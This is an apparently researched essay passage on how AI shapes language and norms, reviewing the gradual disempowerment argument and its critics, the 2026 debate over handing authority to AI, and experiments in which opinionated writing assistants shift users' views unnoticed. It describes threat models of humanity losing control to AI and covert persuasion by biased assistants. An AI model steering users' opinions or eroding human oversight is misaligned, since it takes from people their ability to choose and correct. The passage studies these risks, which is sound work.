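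To see whether human preferences could explain this, Juzek and Ward showed people 30 pairs of abstracts and had them choose one from each pair. The two abstracts were similar in content and length, but one contained many of the words Instruct favoured and the other contained few. They recruited participants in Africa and Southeast Asia, since technology companies often hire raters from the Global South. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that the researchers kept.

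That is a slight preference, and Juzek and Ward suggest that training on many such ratings magnifies it. They did not train a model on their own ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference of this size can make a word eighty times more common. The two Llama versions also differ in other ways, though Juzek and Ward think these are less likely causes. If they are right, the mild preferences of paid raters have helped determine which words appear in a model's output, including for users whose preferences may differ.

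OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is an example of written rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, which set a warm and empathetic default style and gave guidance on formatting such as bullet points. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style could adapt to what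 people prefer, and added a default that models should follow relevant social norms. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

These changes could affect the candidate space in opposite ways. If teachers each get feedback in a style that suits them, their choices should become less correlated. But many users never state a preference, and the model still has to write to them in some style. Without a written rule, that style may depend more on training data and raters' tastes, which outsiders can't inspect as easily as a published document.

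The default on social norms should favour reproducing norms over transforming them, since a model that follows existing norms does less to change them. This default gives less guidance where people disagree about the norm. If half the teachers in a school want balanced essays and the other half want pupils to defend a position, a chatbot that treats either view as the relevant norm will strengthen that view. Under the Spec, the model also approaches questions objectively by default, unless someone asks for a particular perspective. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but it might also make the chatbot more likely to suggest "considers multiple perspectives".

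The line between style and values is open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar to the old one overall. But he objects that OpenAI described what it removed as style guidance, although this included sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", which he regards as more than stylistic preferences. One company's decision about where to draw this line applies to a very large number of users.

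The rules affect users only as far as models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI has measured compliance using a language model that reads the Spec, a conversation and a rubric for the relevant rule, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. Even perfect compliance would not prevent recursive semantic normalization. The new Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". That covers deliberate steering, but the teachers' standards could shift without any model, developer or teacher intending it.

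### The difference from model collapse

Recursive semantic normalization is easy to confuse with model collapse, in which models degrade because developers train them on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that training indiscriminately on model output causes models to lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution.

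In a simple statistical version of this process, someone draws numbers from a bell curve and uses them to estimate the curve's mean and spread. They then discard those numbers, draw the same quantity of new ones from the estimated curve, and repeat. Each estimate contains a small error, which carries into the next round. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the spread eventually shrinks towards zero, so unusual values vanish, while the mean drifts away from its true value.

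Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, while another disagreed because the error had not grown without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) supports this argument by citing a proof that, for a simple type of statistical model, error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it.

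The social process could continue without any further model training. If every developer stopped training models tomorrow, teachers could still copy phrases from existing ones into their rubrics. The harm also differs from model collapse, which makes models worse. The language of school feedback could become narrower even while models improved on every benchmark.

The two processes can still influence each other, because the text that people keep may become training data for later models. Even if human selection filters out bad output, it may not prevent collapse. *Success Can Still Fail* also describes a theoretical result in which repeated training on outputs that people have selected concentrates a model on the preferred ones and reduces diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise consider the loss of diversity and rare cases a more realistic threat than models becoming useless. In the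 school, if teachers always kept the balanced model answer, other kinds could become harder to get over several generations of models.

### Older loops between descriptions and people

Social theorists described similar loops long before chatbots. A looping effect, as Hacking called it, could begin with a medical diagnosis. A patient may start to understand her past through the diagnosis and behave differently, and doctors may then revise it to fit patients like her. MacKenzie studied performativity in finance. If enough traders use a formula to value an option, their trades can move its price towards the formula's answer.

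Liapis and Panagopoulos regard their account as related to Hacking's and MacKenzie's. Hacking's loop works through the classification of people, MacKenzie's through economic action, and theirs through new wording that people may adopt. They also explain when the resulting patterns become norms. The accounts can overlap. If a rubric classifies pupils as "one-sided thinkers" and the pupils change how they argue, that is also an example of Hacking's loop.

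One objection is that print, dictionaries, schools and search engines all standardized language without AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos agree, and claim only that generative AI has a new combination of features. It produces new wording for each request, just when someone is trying to express a thought. It does so quickly and in many fields at once, a few companies supply most of it, and users can't see the choices that shaped it. They think the result could resemble a standard language, but without any identifiable person having set the standard. They make a good case that the process is new in kind, but leave open whether its effects will be larger than those of compulsory schooling or the printed dictionary.

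Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that a community could be justified every time it relied on AI and still end up with fewer ways of describing things. This is their reply to philosophers who might treat the whole matter as a question about testimony, or when a person is justified in believing what an AI system tells her. Each comment that a teacher accepts may be accurate and helpful. The loss, if there is one, appears only when nobody in the school can easily say what is good about an essay that takes a side.

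### From words to concepts

Liapis and Panagopoulos rank the possible changes in levels, each more important and harder to study than the one before. The school examples in the table below are illustrations, and the last column gives Liapis and Panagopoulos's assessment of the evidence.

| Level | Possible change in the school | How researchers could study it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
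| Words | Teachers write "perspectives" more often | Compare word counts with a forecast from earlier trends | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English |
| Phrases and genres | Different teachers' feedback follows the same template | Measure whether variation between writers falls | Emerging |
| Framing and argument | Teachers present every essay topic as having two sides | Run co-writing experiments and follow public debate over time | Experiments, mostly within single sessions |
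| Concepts and inferences | "Well argued" comes to mean "balanced" | Track definitions in dated rubrics and policies | None yet |

They also report no systematic evidence of the three signs of a norm, which could appear at any level.

Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that a change in word frequency is not a change in meaning, and critics may dismiss the evidence about words as a record of passing fashions. Liapis and Panagopoulos use distinctive words as tracers. If people pick up an adjective that a model uses unusually often, and keep using it, this shows that they are adopting and retaining some of the model's language. It remains an open question whether people pick up distinctions and inferences in the same way. People can adopt a new adjective without changing any of their judgments, but a teacher who stops considering one-sided essays well argued will mark them differently.

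To meet the charge that their account could explain any change in language after ChatGPT, Liapis and Panagopoulos list four findings that would count against it:

- If high uptake changed only people's choice of words, the process would be real but shallow.
- If the same changes appeared equally where few people use AI, or began before people adopted it, AI would probably not be the cause.
- If machine wording disappeared after the occasion for which a model generated it, there would be no lasting effect.
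- If machine wording became common but nobody corrected towards it, expected it or codified it, it would have produced habits without norms.

The second and third would damage the account most, because they would remove the link to AI or the persistence it requires. The other two would mainly limit its scope.

Comparing places with high and low AI use can miss AI's influence, because wording spreads between them. If teachers in one district pick up a phrase from chatbots and teachers in the next district pick it up from them, both districts will change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. Checking when the phrase appeared in each district would help, because it should appear first in the one that uses chatbots more.

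The claim that AI can maintain a usage without changing it is even harder to test. If a word's frequency stays the same, AI may have no effect, or it may now be sustaining what people were already writing. Liapis and Panagopoulos say that only evidence of where the text came from can distinguish these possibilities, but they also say that people lose track of a phrase's origin as they make it their own. To tell which explanation is right, a school would need to keep its teachers' drafts and chatbot logs from before the phrase caught on.

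## The argument that humans could lose control of culture and institutions

Teachers who regret adopting a rubric that favours balanced essays can rewrite it. The danger would be much greater if people across a whole society lost the power to make such corrections. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever seeks power. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand work to AI for sensible reasons, and people as a whole would end up with little say in how their societies run.

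Researchers usually call an AI system "aligned" if it does what its developers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies, cultures and states, which are aligned to the extent that they give people what they want. A society can be fairly well aligned in this sense and still contain a good deal of injustice.

### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning comes down to these premises:

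1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on human labour, thought and consent.
2. AI will weaken that dependence, because organizations that replace people with cheaper and more capable machines will outcompete those that don't.
3. As the dependence weakens, these systems will drift away from what people want, and AI will pursue any harmful incentives they already contain more effectively.
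4. Losses of human influence in one system will cause losses in the others.
5. People may then be unable to get their influence back.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government that wants tax revenue and soldiers has to keep enough of its population healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

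The outcome could be more or less severe. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than today but have little influence over what happens next. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because machines can use these more profitably. Only absolute disempowerment would threaten people's survival, but even relative disempowerment could leave them under norms and laws they had not chosen and could not change.

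### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and that workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore account for most of both demand and supply. These figures show that the economy relies on people, but they don't show that this reliance is why it serves them.

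The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their subjects because rulers relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such states with "rentier states", whose income comes largely from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and be less responsive to everyone else.

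This tendency has exceptions. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, presumably in part because its institutions were already strong. If so, a state may keep serving people after it needs them less, provided they secured their rights beforehand.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen challenges the argument's starting point by asking when humans were ever in control. Kulveit and colleagues can mostly accept his point, because they claim only that social systems have served people fairly well, and a system can do that without anyone controlling it.

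Cowen also observes that a single person would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against them, yet societies rarely gang up on individuals who aren't criminals. He expects AI systems to be just as bad at colluding, since Chinese and American ones are unlikely to cooperate much, and thinks lasting checks and balances are far more likely than human disempowerment. But the individual in his example lives under laws made by a state that needs its population, so we can't infer from it how a state would behave if it needed hardly anyone. The argument that humans could lose control also doesn't require AI systems to collude. Rivalry could lead China and the United States to automate their armies and ministries, each because the other is doing so.

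### Is AI different from print?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex ones. A firm can copy a trained model for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement.

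In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are better understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated than as intelligent agents. They compare the models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. On this view, AI could change society profoundly, but historians and social scientists have studied changes of this kind before.

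Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in what models can do from the slower process of organizations adopting them and rearranging their work, which they expect to take decades. They think many people's jobs will eventually consist of directing and checking AI. Their view mainly challenges the premise that competition will push people out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly argues that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and ignore how society shapes that progress.

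Recent evidence is mixed on how quickly AI is replacing humans. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. But Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, argued in an October lecture that if people who believe in human displacement had heard today's systems described five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also admitted he could be wrong, especially if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

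Even if adoption is slow, AI might differ in kind from print. A press in 1520 could produce a thousand copies of a pamphlet, but a person had to write it, and it had no effect until people read it. Today one AI agent can draft a company's complaints policy and others can read and apply it, without any person writing or reading it. Markets and bureaucracies are closer precedents than print, since they often produce results that nobody chose. But they have mostly been made up of people, and a clerk can refuse an order or warn a journalist.

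Farrell and his co-authors' comparison therefore fits a chatbot answering a person's questions better than it fits agents that deal mainly with one another. How much AI differs from earlier technologies depends on how much culture and administration AI systems come to carry on without people, and that could increase even if models stopped improving.

### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as evolving. Ideas, practices and beliefs compete, and the ones people copy survive. A good recipe spreads because it benefits the people who use it. Harmful ideas spread too, often by exploiting people's weaknesses, but the damage has been limited because communities ruined by a belief lose out to others, and the belief tends to disappear with them.

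That limit depends on ideas needing people to spread them. If AI systems write, recommend and read a large share of what circulates, an idea could survive because machines reproduce it easily, even if it harms people. Machines could also test variations on an ideology much faster than people can learn to resist it. Societies took years to become wary of spam and addictive social media feeds, and they may have less time to adapt to persuasive bots or artificial romantic partners.

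Kulveit and colleagues' main example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one model to another through public text. But people made Sydney famous, and companies now usually adjust their models to keep it from reappearing, so the case also shows people correcting the culture. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the episode did little harm.

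They also draw an analogy with many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern tools to make more elaborate art and reach wider audiences, yet remain marginal in the states where they live. Human culture as a whole might flourish in the same way while losing influence. The analogy makes this outcome easier to imagine but is not evidence that it will happen.

The most detailed critique is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power. He agrees that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive and that losing this constraint is a real risk. But he argues that even if AI produces most culture, people with money will still decide what sells. He also argues that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will imitate those who are flourishing.

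Kulveit and colleagues reply that culture shapes consumers' preferences. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of them argues that anyone with overwhelming power to produce culture can also set what people want. The commenter's example is anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have very little money but influence American political debate, including the opinions of people millions of times richer. Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. Another of the paper's defenders doubts that this will help much, since the owners may be shareholders in companies that compete to produce the most effective clickbait.

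A different commenter gives the example of the French court, which read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges. An equally witty writer who flattered the aristocracy might have been more popular there, but such writers were scarce, and AI could end that scarcity. Even if groups who want humans to stay in charge funded only 1% of the AI systems that produce content, and their opponents funded the rest, people would choose the side they already find more appealing, provided both sides could make their content about as engaging as content can be.

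This is a good reason to doubt that quantity alone would win, but it assumes that people's tastes stay fixed while they choose. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose an uptake model in which familiar wording gradually comes to seem appropriate, so a 99% share could affect the standard by which people judge the remaining 1%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how easily repeated exposure changes what people approve of, and experiments can help settle that.

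### States that need fewer citizens

For the state, Kulveit and colleagues describe three links that AI could weaken:

- **Taxes:** if AI systems produce most of the wealth, a government will depend on the companies that run them more than on workers.
- **Force:** police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats the population they come from risks a coup or a revolt. Automated forces would remove much of this check, and automated surveillance could stop protests before they began.
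- **Law:** people write, interpret and enforce laws, and use their discretion when a rule fits a case badly. If AI took over most of this work, the law might become too complex for people to follow without its help.

Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still sign the bills, but AI systems would advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain what the existing law requires. In Searle's terms, people would still accept that a vote of parliament counts as making law. The institution would survive in form while the vote had less and less effect on the outcome. (The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI is already harming civic institutions.)

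The evidence here again comes mostly from analogy with rentier states, and no state has yet automated enough of its work to provide a direct test.

Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose power in this way, but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful and do what they ask, these leaders will be warned before they lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to prevent it. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group of people, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to well-aligned systems.

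One of the paper's authors replies in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that formal power doesn't always bring real power. In the thirteenth century, the English king had a good deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer sets them or decides how the money is spent. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the government as an institution while its human leaders just approve whatever the systems propose.

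Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with these examples, and that of Louis XVI, in mind. To the commenter, this history looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere, than like gradual disempowerment. The objection seems right about how the kings lost power, but the example still shows that an office can keep its title and ceremonies long after its holder has stopped deciding anything.

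The two forecasts may differ little for most people, since someone with no say over the rules would be in much the same position whether a handful of executives made them or nobody did. The difference matters more for fixing the problem, because people can identify and remove a ruling group more easily than they can reverse a process that nobody directs.

### When each system relies on the others

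Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to protect people when another fails moves the problem from one to the other. If wages disappear, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once paid for the government would then depend on it for their living, which gives the state power over them just as it needs their cooperation less. If the state also protects people from harmful AI content, it gains power over what they read.

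In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a February 2025 post, Jan Kulveit complains that critics often play a "shell game" with this difficulty. When he raises the economy, they point to the state; when he raises the state, they point to culture or democracy; and when he raises culture, they return to economics or government. He says each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them assume that some other system still needs people.

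Davidson replies that the systems might equally well keep one another healthy, since they start out fairly healthy. He thinks people would keep their economic power because they own capital. Even without wages, they could have AI invest their savings, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. If people stayed rich, they could use their money to keep their influence over culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues respond that the safety of property depends on the state that enforces it. Unlike workers, who can earn more if they lose their savings, people who live entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on.

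They cite the tobacco industry as an example of harm spreading between systems, because for decades it used its profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. But the case also supports Davidson, because it shows that corrections can spread between systems too. Governments in many countries eventually restricted smoking, and public opinion turned against it. Kulveit is right that a critic can't assume the state will rescue the economy, but he needs to show that the systems would weaken at about the same time. If AI transformed the economy twenty years before it transformed government, voters might have time to act.

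### Irreversibility and value lock-in

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. For example, a country that let AI draft all its laws could return to human drafters while it still had enough of them. After forty years it might have none, and its laws might have become too complicated for a beginner to learn.

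*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Nobody holds this capacity alone, because the goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, culture and competing ideas. People could lose it through many small delegations that each made sense at the time.

Humans could also lose control through value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time. A small group might build its values into the systems that everyone depends on and prevent anyone from changing them. Kulveit and colleagues mostly fear the opposite, a culture that changes faster than ever in directions that people can't steer. Neither a stable culture nor a changing one is necessarily safe, because safety depends on whether people can still revise the values they live by.

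Davidson doubts that culture would drift as far as the argument requires. He says radical change often happens as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. If he is right, longer lives would slow drift but might make lock-in easier. A commenter replies that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the culture. The commenter adds that Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen to nearly everyone.

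Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with help from more capable AI than they have now. Millions of AI systems could research how to make AI more trustworthy while the problem developed. Kulveit objects that companies and governments would build this AI after years of relying on weaker systems, so it would probably serve their interests better than an ordinary citizen's. Another defender of the paper suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and AI takes over afterwards.

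Davidson is surely right that people get more chances to stop a slow change than a sudden one, but they have to recognize it as a problem first. If AI has also influenced what they consider normal, each generation may judge its own loss of influence by the previous generation's standards and find it small.

### Handing over control on purpose

People could also give AI authority deliberately, because they think it would govern better. Davidson argues that if AI were well aligned, not doing so might be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. This could happen if people with enough power chose it, even without competition or a slow loss of human usefulness.

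In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies quarreled publicly over this possibility. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people). Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, saying that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

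Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". A 2024 essay by Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values. But he had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

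Rival executives disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they were building. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads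 AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that support for a handover could fairly be inferred from those remarks and from what other Anthropic leaders had said.

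All these executives say publicly that they want people to remain in charge of society. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible but hard to maintain inside an institution. Marking an exam is a task, but when a model's mark is the official grade, marking also determines who goes to university. A country could reject every proposal to hand control to AI and still hand over most of it, one task at a time.

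Some people in the AI industry seem to expect a handover of control to AI, though they don't want one. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who said he didn't prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome after superintelligence. Ball calls this expectation the "silent consensus" but rejects it himself. The Harvard Crimson reports his view that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. One employee's remark and one executive's impression don't show how common the belief is. It could still help bring about a handover, because people rarely organize against something they consider unavoidable.

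### Changing the rules in advance

A society that wanted to keep its influence could change its basic rules before it lost the power to do so. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asks how a free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency, which is the central question for his team at OpenAI. He begins with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could restrain people who seek power.

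Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue, and keeping laws and institutional procedures simple enough for people to understand. They also propose AI delegates that would represent individual people's interests. Davidson suggests the state could give everyone capital from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year.

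Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Madison's doubt also applies to Davidson's plan, because a later government could change the law and take back the capital. If states respect rights partly because they need their citizens, citizens have the most power to secure new rights while that need lasts. This is a reason to act early, although nobody yet knows which rules would work.

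### Which premises researchers could test

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, but admit that there is no outside standard for how well a whole society serves its people. It is also hard to tell whether AI is helping people do what they want or replacing their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines the problem through people's actual use of language models. It describes one way individual use could contribute to a wider loss of control. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than work by people alone, but still outcompete people working alone because the teams are more efficient. Researchers could compare the two kinds of work to test whether the teams' work does reflect human values less well.

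The table lists measures for each premise. Some come from Kulveit and colleagues, and others follow from the objections to their argument.

| Premise | What researchers could measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Whether governments become less responsive as they rely less on citizens' taxes and labour | Governments that need their citizens less serve them equally well |
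| AI weakens that dependence | AI's share of GDP, of major corporate decisions and of widely read content | The shares level off while models keep improving |
| Systems then drift from what people want | Whether people can still understand, challenge and change decisions in heavily automated institutions | Objections succeed as often as they did before automation |
| Losses spread between systems | Whether companies that rely on AI gain influence over laws and public opinion | Governments or public opinion reliably correct the damage |
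| The loss may be irreversible | How long an institution takes to resume work without AI, and at what cost | Institutions that have used AI for years can still do without it |

The measures for irreversibility are the weakest, because a successful trial in one office can't show that a whole society could do the same.

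## Experiments on individuals who write or talk with AI

Liapis and Panagopoulos's account depends on people adopting what a model suggests, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture depends partly on whether AI can change what people want. Experimenters have tested small versions of both ideas. They randomly assign people to different kinds of AI assistance, or to none, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. They often report the difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers ordinarily vary. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

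### Writing with a biased assistant

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A control group wrote alone. Two other groups had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In one group, the model had hidden instructions to explain why social media is good, and in the other, why it is bad.

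Judges then labelled each sentence of the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the fastest writers differed most from the control group. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still differed from it by about 0.34 standard deviations, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

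In a survey that participants answered afterwards, without the assistant, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted opinion in opposite directions, by about 0.2 standard deviations each. Few participants noticed the bias, and even when the assistant seemed to oppose a participant's own view, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were skewed.

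The posts leaned towards the model's view from the first sentence, whereas they should have moved towards it gradually if the suggestions had worked by convincing people. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that writing itself may have mattered, because people sometimes infer what they think from what they have just said. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which was not designed to establish cause, offers another possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had already filtered the ideas they chose from. This is close to Liapis and Panagopoulos's point about the candidate space.

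Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic in one session, with an assistant much more biased than most real products. They did not check whether the shift lasted, and thought it probably didn't.

A larger successor appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments on subjects such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The shift also occurred in people who accepted none of the suggestions, so it can't have come only from accepting the AI's text. About three-quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

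The researchers also tried a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, but people remained highly susceptible to the AI's suggestions. That may be because writers can't learn from such a notice which way the suggestions lean. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that flipping an election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. But the shift in views would have to last until polling day and change votes as well as survey answers.

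### Suggestions that nobody set out to bias

Most companies don't instruct their writing assistants to oppose the death penalty, so an assistant that hasn't been told to favor any view is a better test of ordinary use. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) considered telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to make American suggestions, but found that it already did so unless the writer had supplied some Indian context.

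Researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned them to write with or without an AI model's autocomplete. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations.

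Indians who used the AI assistant wrote more like unassisted Americans, by 0.22 standard deviations. Americans who used it also wrote more like unassisted Indians, but by only 0.12 standard deviations.

The emails show that AI changed more than which dishes people named. A simple classifier could tell whether the writer was Indian or American in 83% of emails written without AI. With AI, its accuracy fell to 60%, close to the 55% or so it would have reached by always answering "Indian". Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the assistant had a similar effect on errors in both groups.

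In the essays about Diwali, unassisted writers often described the religious context and rituals of worship. Assisted writers were more likely to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which is accurate but could also describe many other festivals. The assistant's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three Indian writers who used the assistant chose sushi as a favourite food, while none of those writing alone did.

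This experiment was small, and its statistics make the results look more certain than they are, because the similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people as separate observations. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't test whether participants kept writing this way without the assistant, or whether the three sushi enthusiasts actually preferred sushi. But people have a practical reason to keep using such a tool, since the Indian participants finished each task 35% faster with it.

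### What readers think the writer believes

An AI assistant might change how other people perceive a writer's opinion without changing the opinion itself. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested this in five studies. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT also wrote a paragraph based on the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. The model and the type of input were randomly assigned. Then 10,017 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved.

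Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. The AI's paragraphs made writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.8) and slightly less angry (by 3.7) than their own unaided writing did. Readers also thought the writers were richer and better educated. These distortions were about half as large when the model had the writer's full paragraph to improve or rewrite as when it had only a rating.

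The assistant also made the writers seem more alike. Readers' impressions of the writers varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 qualities they judged. Writers who had sounded unsure of themselves came across as a good deal more confident, while those who already sounded confident changed little.

This matters for norms because people learn what others think largely from what they say. If a thousand hesitant people post opinions an assistant has made firmer, a reader may conclude that the public is more certain and more divided than it is. Röttger and colleagues raise this possibility, but they asked readers about individual writers, not about public opinion.

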